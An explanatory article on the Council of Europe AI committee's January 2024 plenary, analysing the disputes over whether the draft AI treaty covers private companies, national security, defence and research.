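# The ninth plenary of the Council of Europe's AI committee, January 2024: the dispute over the treaty's scope and exemptions

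## The committee, the timetable and what the January meeting decided

The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) held its ninth plenary in Strasbourg from 23 to 26 January 2024. Delegates began the third and final reading of a draft treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (the Convention). Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024, and the first countries signed it on 5 September. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page describes it as the first legally binding international treaty in its field.

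In January, states had still not agreed on the treaty's scope, meaning the actors and activities to which its duties apply. The open questions were whether it would bind private companies, whether states could exempt national security and defence, and how far it would cover research. The official papers show that delegates discussed the scope, but not what each government wanted. The evidence for individual governments' positions, and for the claim that the talks reached deadlock, comes mainly from press reports and commentary on them.

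### The committee and its rules

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. Its 46 member states include all 27 EU states. *Legally binding international treaty on AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, notes that the Council of Europe, unlike the EU, cannot make laws. The Council instead encourages states to sign agreements, including the European Convention on Human Rights and the 1981 data protection treaty, Convention 108.

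The Committee of Ministers, through which member governments take decisions, created the CAI for the years 2022 to 2025. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023) gives each member state one vote. The United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See, Israel, Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay could send representatives without a vote. Australia gained the same access on 13 December 2023. These observer states negotiated alongside the members and could later sign the treaty. The EU also had no vote, and the European Commission negotiated for it on matters that belong exclusively to the EU. Civil society groups, bar associations and business bodies such as the International Chamber of Commerce also attended without a vote.

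Having no vote disadvantaged the observer states less than one might expect. Under the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021), an ad hoc committee such as the CAI votes only on procedure. On substance, members seek a unanimous recommendation. If they cannot agree on one, they make a majority recommendation and record the dissenting opinions. An observer can propose wording, but the proposal can go to a vote only if a member sponsors it. The same rules close the meetings to the public, which is a large part of why the official record contains so little.

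The committee left most of the drafting to a smaller Drafting Group, which it set up in September 2022 and limited to potential Parties to the treaty, meaning states and the European Union. Non-member governments could therefore join, but civil society could not. AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials, the Istanbul Bar Association and several other observers protested in a letter to the Chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, and asked at least to watch the drafting. Four member states spoke in favour of closer observation, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the January 2023 plenary, but the committee upheld its decision.

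Schneider offered a working method in return. The whole committee would meet formally, in plenary, before and after every Drafting Group meeting. Anyone in the plenary could propose text before the drafting session. Within a few days of the session, everyone would receive the new wording with the reasons for each change, and could comment again. Civil society groups could thus respond to the results of the negotiations without being present for them.

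### From the July draft to the final reading

The committee was already late by January 2024. Its first mandate, the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), set a deadline of 15 November 2023 for the treaty, and the new mandate moved it to 30 April 2024. In practice the text had to be ready at the tenth plenary in March, so that the Committee of Ministers could adopt it in the first week of May at a meeting marking the organisation's 75th anniversary. That left two plenaries, with informal drafting meetings in between.

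The treaty's scope had looked much simpler the previous summer. After the first reading, Schneider and the Secretariat (the Council of Europe staff who serve the committee) prepared the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 7 July. Its Article 4 applied the treaty to the design, development, use and decommissioning of any AI system with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It did not distinguish between public bodies and private companies. A second paragraph excluded research and development unless the systems were tested or otherwise used in ways that could cause such interference. The article contained no exemption for national security or defence, but an opening passage in the chapter on principles allowed restrictions on those grounds where a Party's domestic law and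 international obligations already permitted them.

An asterisk marked Article 4 as a proposal that the committee had not yet discussed. The broad clause is therefore good evidence of what the Chair and the Secretariat proposed, but not of what governments had accepted. The Drafting Group met informally on 12 July and on 6 and 7 September, according to a Council of Europe list of decisions. By the autumn, the delegations clearly disagreed. At the October plenary, an official called for a legally correct and clear solution that would take account of their "divergent positions", a phrase that the Secretariat kept in its report (Council of Europe, 2023).

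Delegates finished the second reading at the eighth plenary, on 5–8 December. The Drafting Group worked before the plenary so that delegations outside the group could negotiate on a finished text. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the December plenary lists two discussions that matter for January. Delegates asked whether to add an "opt-out" for the private sector to the options on scope. They also asked whether a duty to adopt measures that "seek to ensure" an outcome was strong enough, or whether the treaty needed obligations of result.

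A state under an obligation of result breaches the treaty if the outcome does not occur. Under an obligation of means, a state breaches the treaty only if it fails to take suitable steps towards the outcome.

This meeting produced the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 18 December, which was the published basis for the final reading. The committee had decided to make it public, according to Digital Watch's *9th Meeting of Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, although the January agenda still listed it as confidential. The December draft replaced July's single scope clause with three options on companies and research, four on national security and a separate proposal to exclude national defence. Every provision remained subject to scrutiny reservations, so governments could still reopen any of them.

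The Bureau, a small steering group of committee members, met for two hours on 12 January. It reviewed the treaty's scope, the possible exemption for security and defence, the provisions on remedies and procedural safeguards, and the framework for managing risks and impacts. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024) on the session, the members agreed that the coming meetings should concentrate on finding wording for the unresolved points. Under the committee's rules, the Bureau could not settle any of these points itself.

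The Drafting Group then met informally on 17 and 18 January and suggested changes to some provisions. The committee received the revised draft and a summary of the discussion on 19 January, four days before the plenary opened. The rules normally call for three weeks' notice of documents that need a decision, with an exception if no member objects.

### The four days in Strasbourg

The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2024) lists representatives from 40 of the 46 member states. Bulgaria, Cyprus, Iceland, Luxembourg, Montenegro and North Macedonia had none. Canada, which had no vote, listed 14 people, while France and Germany listed two each. The Council of Europe's *Agenda* (2023) put the plenary session before the Drafting Group session.

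Schneider opened by telling delegations to leave the black text in the circulated draft alone, make no new proposals, and use their time to clarify positions and find compromises on the passages in red. Hanne Juncher, the Council of Europe director responsible for the area, reminded them that they had to finish in March. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024) on the January plenary, which the Secretariat completed on 30 January, records both interventions.

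The first issue on the Secretariat's list is scope. Delegations raised "the need for a comprehensive scope", including national security, national defence and the activities of public and private actors. The phrase suggests support for a broad treaty, but the Secretariat did not say how many delegations had used it or who had objected. The entry does not mention research, although the December draft still contained competing texts on it.

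Delegates next discussed the definition of an AI system. The July draft had covered any algorithmic system that used computational methods to generate content or to assist or replace human decisions. By December, when the OECD presented its own updated definition to the committee, the draft referred to a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. In January, they asked whether the new definition was complete and whether it should account for a possible loss of human agency and control. Some also wanted to define the AI "lifecycle", a term that the scope article and many of the duties depended on.

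Delegates also returned to the choice between "ensure" and "seek to ensure", particularly in Article 5 on democratic processes and Article 8 on accountability. Other points concerned children's rights, media freedom and fair elections, and the wording of the article on privacy. Delegates disagreed over whether remedies should cover "violations of human rights" or the wider "unlawful harm or damage to the rights of individuals and legal persons". One proposal would have required the Conference of the Parties, the body in which treaty members meet, to convene within a year of the treaty's entry into force.

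None of this produced a decision on wording, and all three disputes over scope were formally still open when the Strasbourg meeting ended. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2024), which the committee adopted on the last day, records only procedural steps. The plenary made comments and proposals and instructed the Drafting Group to take them into account. The Drafting Group then examined the text and told the Secretariat to send out a revised version before the group's next informal meeting, to be held online on 8 February. The committee scheduled its tenth plenary for 11 to 14 March.

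The Secretariat's report attributed no position to any state, recorded no vote and mentioned no deadlock. The missing vote means little, because the rules did not allow one on substance. The lack of any mention of a deadlock is also weak evidence that there was none, because delegates met in private and the report is a list of topics. Still, the Secretariat had disclosed a little more on other occasions, when it counted the four states that sided with civil society in January 2023 and when it noted the "divergent positions" of October.

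### Reports of a weaker text

The press account was far less neutral. Euractiv, a news outlet that covers EU policy, reported on the revised text of 26 January, and Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* summarises that report. According to the summary, the plenary failed to decide whether the treaty would cover private companies, and the draft had become closer to a declaration than to a binding agreement. Provisions on the protection of health and the environment, on trust in AI systems and on human oversight had disappeared. The summary identifies no source inside the talks and wrongly calls the Council of Europe's 46 members "member states of the EU", so its details deserve some caution.

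A comparison of the published July and December drafts shows that much of the softening took place before the January meeting. Square brackets in the drafts mark wording that delegates had not agreed on.

| Subject | July 2023 draft | December 2023 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic institutions | "necessary measures to ensure" | "measures that seek to ensure" |
| Accountability | "measures necessary to ensure" | "measures [that seek] to ensure" |
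| Privacy | "shall ensure" | whole article in brackets, with "[that seek to]" as an option |
| Knowing that one is dealing with an AI system | a right to know, unless obvious | Parties "shall [seek to] ensure" notification |
| Health and the environment | no separate article | Article 11, with "[and the environment]" in brackets |
| Trust in AI systems | no separate article | Article 12, entirely in brackets |

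The December draft already used "seek to ensure" in Article 5, without brackets, five weeks before the plenary ended. It also included the phrase as a bracketed option in Articles 8, 10, 12 and 15. The change did not affect every duty, since the general article on human rights kept the verb "ensure" in both versions. The firmer July wording was largely the Chair's proposal, so its loss does not prove that governments withdrew from something they had agreed.

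Squire Patton Boggs (2024), a law firm commenting in April on the later March text, thought that "seek to ensure" implied a recommendation more than an obligation. That goes somewhat too far for the December wording, under which each Party "shall adopt or maintain" measures with the stated aim, so a government that did nothing would be in breach. The critics still have a point, because weak measures would be much harder to challenge.

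The reported deletions are more likely to have happened during the January meeting. In its summary of the plenary discussion, the Secretariat noted requests to give health and the environment more prominence in Article 11, including mental and neurological health and the use of water and energy, so the article evidently still existed then. If it was missing from the text of 26 January, it was probably deleted during the Drafting Group's session later that week. That would have been a real loss, since the duty to preserve health was not in brackets in December, but it would also have returned the treaty to its position in July, when no such article existed.

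The official report also suggests a milder explanation for why the word "trust" disappeared. Delegates discussed shortening the title of Article 12 from "reliability and trust" to "reliability" and using "trust" and "trustworthiness" in the preamble and the explanatory report. This would take the word out of the operative duties but keep it in the treaty package.

The comparison is less clear for human oversight. The December draft had no separate article on it, but Article 7 required "adequate transparency and oversight requirements", and Article 15 opened by recognising the importance of human review, with "oversight" as a bracketed alternative. The July draft had gone further in one respect by giving people the option of dealing with a human being where appropriate, but that option was gone by December. Digital Watch does not identify which article lost its reference to oversight. This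 matters because removing the duty in Article 7 would have had far more effect than deleting a few introductory words in Article 15.

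## Whether the treaty should bind private companies

No version of the Convention under discussion in January would have bound companies directly. The treaty places duties on states, and these affect a company only when a government carries them out by passing a law, issuing guidance or supervising the company. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compares this with the European Convention on Human Rights, which also reaches private actors through the state's duty to protect people from them. Delegates therefore disagreed about how much each state would have to do about private AI, and whether it could choose to do nothing.

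The first two published drafts, from June 2022 and February 2023, expressly covered both public and private actors. The July 2023 draft dropped that wording, which Stoyanova reads as the end of direct regulation of companies. However, the July clause was still general enough to include companies, and one of the three December options kept the same approach.

### The three options in the December draft

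Under Option A, the Convention would apply to activities in the lifecycle of any AI system with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The clause did not mention who carried out the activity, so a state would have the same duties for a bank's AI system as for a tax office's.

Option B would have applied the Convention in full only to "public authorities or entities acting on their behalf". For private entities, each Party would have undertaken "to take appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention". Governments would therefore have had a duty regarding companies, but wide discretion over how to meet it.

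Option C had the same general scope as Option A, but its chapter on implementation set different duties for public authorities and private entities. For public authorities, a Party would have to take "all appropriate measures, including legislation", to ensure that their activities met the treaty's requirements. For private entities, it would undertake "to take steps to address progressively risks and impacts". The draft does not define "progressively". Similar wording appears in the 1966 Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which the draft's preamble cites. States must start acting on that covenant promptly but may take years to achieve the full result.

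All three options would have given every Party some duty regarding private companies, with no opt-in or opt-out, though Options B and C would have required much less than Option A. The two proposals that dominated press coverage in January would both have let a state reduce that duty, and the American one would have let a state remove it entirely.

### Public bodies only, with an opt-in

The wording of the American proposal is public only because Euractiv obtained it. Euractiv reported in June 2023 that the United States had presented the text at a plenary the week before. Under the proposal, any Party could "declare the extent to which this Convention shall apply within its jurisdiction" beyond AI systems designed, developed or used "by or on behalf of the Party". It could do so on signing, on ratifying or at any later time. A state that made no declaration would have duties only for its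 own AI and that of its contractors.

Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025) gives the fullest account of the American reasons, citing numbered interviews. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and the Biden administration could act only within existing law. Its executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. US negotiators could therefore accept binding rules on government use of AI, including use by private contractors, but not on the private sector in general. They insisted that the United States could sign only if covering private companies was opt-in. They also thought a treaty on government use would be valuable in itself, as an agreement among democracies on what states should and should not do with AI.

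This argument is serious because a government that promises to regulate companies without the legal power to do so may breach the treaty as soon as it joins. The proposal also allowed a later administration to extend the treaty to companies if Congress passed a law.

Accounts of who supported the United States differ slightly. Euractiv named the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel in June 2023, while Hoxtell's interviewees named Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. Computerworld's *US pushes to weaken international human rights treaty* correctly identifies the United Kingdom as a member state, though several accounts describe all of these countries as observers. British support mattered because a member could deny the committee the unanimous recommendation that its rules aim for. In CircleID's *The World’s First Treaty on AI* (2024), even Global Partners Digital, a civil society group that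 attended the plenaries, relied on leaks and journalists' commentary to describe the American position.

The argument for wide participation also had support inside the EU. Hoxtell lists Germany, France, Spain, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Ireland, Hungary and Romania among the governments that preferred a treaty with many members to an ambitious text with few. CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty* reports that seven of these governments supported the limited scope itself. This is a stronger claim, because a government could dislike the American proposal and still accept it in return for the American signature.

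Exempting private companies from the treaty would have little effect in EU states, because the EU's AI Act, then close to adoption, would regulate companies there anyway. The exemption would matter more in the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, where the AI Act would not automatically become law.

American trade associations wanted the US government to keep its position. The Chamber of Progress, the Developers Alliance and the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken on 24 January 2024, the second day of the plenary. They objected to giving "an unelected European body" authority over American companies while elected lawmakers were still working on the subject (SIIA, 2024). Congress had held dozens of hearings, and state legislatures were considering more than 170 AI bills. Leading companies had already promised the White House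 to submit new systems to outside testing and label AI-generated content, and the associations feared that treaty obligations might conflict with those promises.

The associations also expected European lawmakers to use a treaty on AI to discriminate against American companies. As evidence, they cited the six "gatekeeper" companies that the European Commission had named under the EU's Digital Markets Act, of which five were American and none European.

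The last point is weak, because the Digital Markets Act is EU law and the Council of Europe has no power to designate companies or fine them. The complaint about an unelected body is also weakened by the fact that the treaty would bind the United States only if the country ratified it. The argument about timing is stronger, because a treaty concluded in March could have committed the US government to a position before Congress had taken one.

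Companies in the talks seem to have been less worried than the letter suggests. According to Hoxtell, private-sector participants, who included Meta, Microsoft and IBM, offered little input because they expected a treaty of general principles that would place no new direct obligations on them. Their attendance fell considerably after the July draft came out.

Critics questioned whether the concession would achieve anything. *Softening Stance*, an unsigned rewrite of Euractiv's report on the January plenary, cites unnamed insiders who saw almost no chance that Congress would ratify the treaty. It is the Senate that must approve a treaty, by a two-thirds majority. If the insiders were right, the other states would have lowered the standard for everyone in return for an American signature without full legal force. The doubt applied only to the United States, though, and an opt-in might still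 have brought in Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom as full Parties.

### Coverage by default, with an opt-out

The European Commission prepared to oppose the American plan in early January. According to Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*, the Commission argued that automatically exempting companies would weaken human rights protection in the private sector and conflict with international law. It also wanted the treaty to match the AI Act, which applies to public and private bodies. Commission officials told Hoxtell that the treaty had to show that both kinds of body had responsibilities, even if states had some flexibility in how to apply them.

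Digital Watch does not specify which international law the Commission had in mind. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, set out the most likely version of the argument in an opinion of April 2024. The opinion, quoted in *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*, noted that states have "positive obligations" to protect people from human rights abuses by private actors. The Assembly based this on European Court of Human Rights case law and UN principles for business. Weaker rules for companies would therefore create "a significant loophole".

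A narrow AI treaty would not have removed the duties that European states already had under the European Convention on Human Rights. The United States, Canada and Japan are not parties to that convention, so its case law does not bind them. The AI treaty could have created a new commitment for them, which helps explain why its scope mattered so much to both sides.

The Commission then offered a compromise under which states would have to apply the treaty to companies by default but could opt out. *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* (2024), a Squire Patton Boggs article in the National Law Review, describes a time-limited opt-out that covered only certain obligations. Digital Watch reports that the Commission meant the compromise to meet American concerns. The idea was probably not new, since delegates had discussed an "opt-out" for the private sector in December.

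The time limit was a problem for the United States because, if Congress had not passed a law by the time the opt-out expired, the administration would have faced the obligation it had tried to avoid. Civil society groups thought the offer conceded too much, because it still let governments exclude companies from part of a human rights treaty.

### Equal coverage without exceptions

Civil society groups published two open letters during the plenary, both asking for a single standard. The first came from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit with observer status. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) dates its call for signatures to 23 January, the opening day, and refers to a Euractiv article of 10 January about the Commission's plans. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate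 exemption* reports that hundreds of AI experts signed and urged negotiators not "to abdicate our rights".

The industry letter came a day later in response to this one, according to SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts*. The headline states the opposite of the associations' position, since they wanted the treaty to leave companies out.

The second letter came from a wider coalition, which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) joined on 25 January, according to its *Civil society coalition calls for a comprehensive AI Convention* (2024). AlgorithmWatch counted more than 30 organisations behind the letter in a press release from the same week, *Europe’s Approach to AI regulation*. The coalition reissued the letter before the final plenary, and by then it had over 90 organisations, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The Council of Europe’s Convention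 on AI* (2024). The March date on the version in circulation is therefore that of the second release.

ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024) asks states "to cover equally the public and private sectors" and to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. The signatories argued that private companies provide most AI systems and often use them too. They said a treaty that let states leave companies out would give those companies a "blank check" and do little for the people affected by their systems. Critics cited by Digital Watch argued that leaving companies out would weaken the treaty's credibility, because most AI research and development takes place in the private sector.

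Canadian groups and experts made the argument to their own government in an open letter, described in CADE's *Canadian civil society and experts rally against private sector carve-outs*. They contrasted Canada's reported position in Strasbourg with its support for human-centred AI elsewhere, and warned that the position could endanger the EU's recognition of Canadian data protection, on which transfers of personal data depend. Canada's Parliament was considering a bill on consumer privacy and AI at the time.

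The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's data protection watchdog, added a procedural objection on 11 March, the opening day of the final plenary. The committee's mandate called for a binding instrument "of a transversal character", one that cuts across sectors. EDPS (2024) argues that a treaty limited to public authorities and their contractors would contradict that aim. But the United States could rely on the mandate as easily as its critics could, because in June 2022 member governments had also told the committee to write a treaty that was "conducive to innovation, and open to participation by non-member States".

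The main objection to equal coverage was that it might drive away the countries with the largest AI companies. Hickok and Shattuck (2024) answered this objection in March in *Time for An International Treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Merve Hickok, CAIDP's president, and John Shattuck, who taught diplomacy at Tufts University, proposed that states write a comprehensive treaty, give hesitant governments more time and, if absolutely necessary, let the United States take an exception for itself when it ratified. This would keep the common standard high for everyone else. The proposal was close to the Commission's opt-out, which suggests that at least some campaigners cared more about the default than about ruling out all exceptions.

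Hickok and Shattuck also pointed out that the United States had helped lead the work on the OECD's 2019 AI principles, which did not distinguish between public and private systems. This suggests that the United States did not object in principle to common standards for companies. However, the OECD principles are not binding, and the American objection was to binding rules.

### What the default would change for a job applicant

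Suppose a private retailer ranks job applicants using software that was trained on the retailer's past decisions and gives women lower scores. Article 9 of the December draft required measures aimed at ensuring respect for equality, including gender equality. The rule for companies would have determined whether the state owed those measures to the retailer's applicants.

| Rule | The state's duty concerning the retailer | How the state could avoid or soften the duty |
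|---|---|---|
| Option A | The same as for a public employer | No exception for companies |
| Option B | "Appropriate steps" | Choose mild steps, such as guidance for employers |
| Option C | Steps that address the risk "progressively" | Start with guidance and postpone strict rules |
| US opt-in | None, unless the state extends the treaty to companies | Make no declaration |
| Commission opt-out | The same as for a public employer, unless the state opts out | Declare an opt-out, reportedly for certain duties and a limited time |

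If a ministry used the same software, or paid the retailer's supplier to screen candidates on its behalf, the treaty would apply in full under all five rules. National law against discrimination would still apply to the retailer in every case. The rules differ in whether the state has promised other countries that it will deal with the problem, and whether those countries can question it if it does not.

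The applicant could get the same result under the opt-in and the opt-out, since a determined government could exclude the retailer under either. They differ when a government does nothing, perhaps because it is busy or divided. Under the opt-in, the retailer and other companies stay outside the treaty until a government makes a declaration to include them, so campaigners in each country have to persuade their government to make one. Under the opt-out, the treaty covers companies until a government formally excludes them.

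Opting out is also more politically awkward than not opting in, because a government has to announce that part of a human rights treaty will not apply to its companies, and opponents can hold the announcement against it. Euractiv noted in June 2023 that the opt-in would spare governments this embarrassment. The reported time limit on opt-outs would have made them harder to maintain, because a government that wanted to keep its companies exempt would have had to defend the decision again or accept the duty.

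### The reported deadlock

Digital Watch, summarising Euractiv, says the January plenary ended in a stalemate between the American opt-in and the Commission's opt-out. Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a law firm's note, says the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom had threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. The note gives no source for the threat and treats the United Kingdom as an observer. It is dated 10 January but describes the meeting of 23 to 26 January, so at least part of it must have been written later.

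These accounts may all go back to the same Euractiv report, so their agreement adds little evidence. Freshfields wrote more cautiously on 31 January that the treatment of private companies remained unsettled and that the United States was understood to oppose coverage by default. The Council of Europe's own report records no outcome, so it is consistent with both the earlier accounts and Freshfields's.

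*Softening Stance* faults both sides for inflexibility, but also repeats a claim by unnamed insiders that the Chair and the Secretariat had favoured the American arguments. Euractiv had reported a possible motive in June 2023, citing an anonymous source who said the Council of Europe hoped for American money to promote the treaty, as it already received for its convention on cybercrime. No official document supports either claim.

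According to *Softening Stance*, only the opt-in and the opt-out were still under negotiation at the end of the week. If that is correct, negotiators had already dropped the equal coverage that the open letters demanded.

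## Whether to exempt national security, defence and research

The two main negotiators seem to have swapped positions on national security. According to interviews cited by Hoxtell, American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, while the European Commission had no mandate from EU governments to include it.

### From exceptions to exemptions

The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 6 January, excluded AI systems "used for purposes related to national defense" but had no exemption for national security. By June, governments were discussing a broader exemption that would also cover national security, according to Euractiv's *From EU’s AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* (2023).

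The July draft dropped the exclusion for defence and relied instead on the opening clause of its chapter on principles. The draft's grounds for exceptions went well beyond security and defence, and included public safety, health, morals, important economic interests and the prosecution of crime. However, the clause let governments use only exceptions that they already had.

The clause also applied to only one chapter. An intelligence service might have relied on it to limit transparency about a surveillance programme. The clause did not affect the duty to keep AI compatible with human rights or the duties on remedies and risk management, which were outside that chapter.

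By December, the exceptions clause was gone from the draft and the argument had moved to Article 3, on scope. This made the dispute more consequential, because none of the treaty's duties apply to an activity outside its scope.

### Four texts on national security

The Council of Europe's December draft set out four possible clauses on national security, labelled A, A2, B and C. Delegates could have combined any of these with any of the three options on private companies.

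| Security option | What a Party could do | Interests protected | Link to those interests | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Not apply the treaty | "Essential" security interests | The AI must serve "to protect" them | Respect for international law, including human rights law, and for democratic institutions and processes |
| A2 | Not apply the treaty | Its own "essential" security interest | The activity must "seek to protect" it | Respect for international law, including human rights law |
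| B | Take security measures without the treaty limiting it | Its security interests, essential or not | The Party "determines" that the measures are necessary | Consistency with its international obligations, including human rights law |
| C | Restrict "the application of provisions" | "Essential" security interests | The activity must be necessary | Respect for international law, including human rights law |

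The word "essential" would have kept Options A, A2 and C from covering routine security work. Option B lacked the word, so a government could have used that option for any interest it plausibly connected with national security. But the draft does not define "essential", so critics could have cited the word to contest an exemption, but the limit would have been unclear.

Option B also let the government concerned judge whether an activity was necessary. Other Parties could have questioned whether it had really made that judgement, but could hardly have challenged the judgement itself. Under Option C, they could have argued that the activity was not necessary. Options A and A2 had no test of necessity and depended only on the activity's purpose. A2 was slightly looser here, since an activity can "seek to protect" security without succeeding.

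Option C was weaker than it looks, because it required the AI activity to be necessary but not the restriction itself. It looks the most restrained of the options because it refers to restricting provisions rather than setting aside the whole treaty. But once a government had shown that it needed a surveillance system, it could have claimed the right to restrict any provision, including those that would not have interfered with the system.

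All four options required respect for international human rights law. An agency that violated human rights would therefore have lost the exemption, and its government would also have breached the AI treaty. But someone would first have had to establish the violation, and the exemption would have removed transparency and risk assessment duties that could help reveal one. Option B was again the loosest. The other three allowed the exemption only "if" the activity complied, whereas Option B described the measures as "consistent with" the Party's "applicable" obligations. States disagree about how far human rights treaties apply to their agents abroad, so the word "applicable" could matter a good deal in foreign intelligence.

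Only Option A added a condition requiring respect for democratic institutions and processes. Human rights law already protects voters, journalists and demonstrators as individuals. The condition could also have covered harm to an institution, such as surveillance that weakens parliament's control over the intelligence services, even where no individual could prove a violation.

### A face-recognition system in an intelligence agency

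Suppose a civilian intelligence agency buys a commercial face-recognition system and runs it on footage from railway stations to find a suspected foreign spy. The agency is a public authority, so the dispute over private companies does not affect its use of the system. Without an exemption, the government would have to meet the treaty's obligations on oversight, privacy, remedies and risk management.

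Under Option A, the government could leave all of these duties aside, because catching a foreign spy protects an essential interest and the text mentions counter-intelligence. The search would still have to comply with human rights law, including the other passengers' right to privacy. A2 would give the same result, although its reference to intelligence work was still in brackets.

Option B would require less argument, because the government could decide that the search was necessary without anyone else having to agree that the spy threatened an essential interest.

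Under Option C, the government would have to be able to defend the search as necessary, perhaps because ordinary surveillance had failed. It could then restrict the duties that would reveal the operation, such as the duty to tell passengers about the system. It would have less reason to restrict a confidential check of whether the software misidentifies some ethnic groups more often than others, although the wording would probably let it restrict that too.

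If the agency used the same system to identify people at a peaceful opposition rally, this would probably fail the human rights condition in all four options, because it interferes with privacy and freedom of assembly. Option A would also allow an objection based on respect for democratic processes. Under Option B, the government could still insist that it considered the operation necessary, and the dispute would depend on human rights law alone.

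None of the security options would exempt the vendor's sales to shops or football clubs. The rule for private companies would determine whether the treaty covered those sales.

The drafters had this kind of surveillance in mind. One bracketed version of the preamble condemned the use of AI by "some States" for repression, "often by leveraging private sector tools". Governments were considering this criticism of other states in a document that would have exempted much of their own surveillance.

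### Defence without conditions

The December draft had a single proposal on defence, which was that the treaty would not apply to AI systems "used for purposes pertaining to national defence". This was almost the same wording as in January 2023. The clause did not mention essential interests, necessity, human rights law or democratic institutions. Human rights law would still have bound armed forces, but the AI treaty would have added nothing to it.

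If the agency in the example belonged to the defence ministry, its government could argue that the search for the spy was defence work. None of the conditions in the four security options would then apply. The draft defines neither "national security" nor "national defence", so a government that disliked the conditions would have had good reason to classify such work as defence.

The exclusion was also unclear about systems with both civilian and military uses. It covered activities in the lifecycle of systems used for defence, not only the military use of those systems. Read literally, it could have exempted a face-recognition product from the treaty entirely once an army began using it, even when the police used it. A more sensible reading would exclude only the army's use, but the wording allowed both.

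The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) later proposed to close part of this gap by allowing restrictions for both national security and national defence only where the activities complied with international human rights law.

### Arguments for and against a security exemption

EU governments argued that they should control their own security. The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded military uses but did not expressly exempt national security. According to Hoxtell, member states objected, citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each state. They got a wider exemption in the AI Act, and the Commission then received no mandate to include national security in the Council of Europe treaty.

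The EU provision explains why the Commission could not give way, but it is a weaker argument for the exemption itself. It divides powers between the EU and its member states. It does not prevent those states from accepting limits on their security services in a human rights treaty, and all of them have done so under the European Convention on Human Rights.

US officials wanted the treaty to cover national security because any government could eventually apply to become a Party. They feared that states with poor human rights records, such as China, could join and then use a security exemption to protect their worst practices. If the treaty covered security, such states would have to accept real limits or stay out. US officials also thought that democracies should not set an example by making exceptions for themselves. Hoxtell reports that the United States eventually gave way because the EU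 and others could not change their position. He does not say when, so it is unclear what the American delegation was still asking for in January.

CAIDP records that civil society groups had made a similar point in September 2023, warning that security exemptions could help authoritarian governments. The United States was these groups' main opponent on private companies, but on security exemptions it was closer to them than the Commission was.

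The campaigners had held this position since before the negotiations began. AlgorithmWatch's *Joint Civil Society Statement ahead of Inaugural Meeting* (2022) said that civil society would oppose any treaty that left out national security and potential dual-use systems (those with both civilian and military uses). Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), a Swiss digital rights group, published a joint statement repeating the demand shortly before the July draft came out.

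The September statement, from the Conference of INGOs, gave the fullest legal reasons. The Conference brings together international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, and the European Center for Not-for-profit Law (ECNL) represented it on the committee. The European Convention on Human Rights has no blanket exemption for national security. It allows certain rights to be restricted for security reasons, but only if the restriction is provided for by law and is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The statement therefore proposed that negotiators either leave national security out of the treaty and let national courts balance security against rights, or mention it as a ground for restrictions that had to pass these tests.

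This is a good answer to the claim that security agencies cannot work under human rights rules, since European ones have done so for decades. It also addresses proportionality, which none of the four options in December required, except indirectly through the reference to human rights law.

The campaigners sometimes overstated their case. ECNL's open letter objected to "the unconditional waiving" of safeguards in international, European and national law. An exemption from the AI treaty would not have waived any other law, and all four security options had conditions. The phrase describes the defence clause much more accurately.

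No public source shows which governments proposed or supported any of the four options or the competing texts on research. Stoyanova mentions only one published compilation of governments' comments, and it concerns the first draft of 2022.

### Research and unreleased products

Research caused less conflict. Hoxtell calls it a minor area of contention, although the December draft contained almost every possible answer.

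Option A kept the July draft's exclusion of research and development, except for testing or use that could cause harm. For example, the treaty would not cover a laboratory training a face-recognition model, but testing the model on commuters would bring the work within its scope.

Option B left two choices in brackets. One was whether to exclude only "research" or "research and development". The other was whether the work would come back under the treaty through testing or use, as in Option A, or through designing or developing the system in a potentially harmful way. The wording on design and development would have left little of the exclusion, because a risky design would have been enough even if nobody had tested or used the system. A separate bracketed proposal, listed after Option B, would instead have expressly included research involved in designing, developing or using AI.

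Option C kept research within the treaty's general scope but provided that the treaty would not "prevent" research and development that complied with a Party's domestic law. A government could still require researchers to assess risks, since an assessment does not prevent the work, but the treaty could hardly oblige it to stop a project that its own law allowed.

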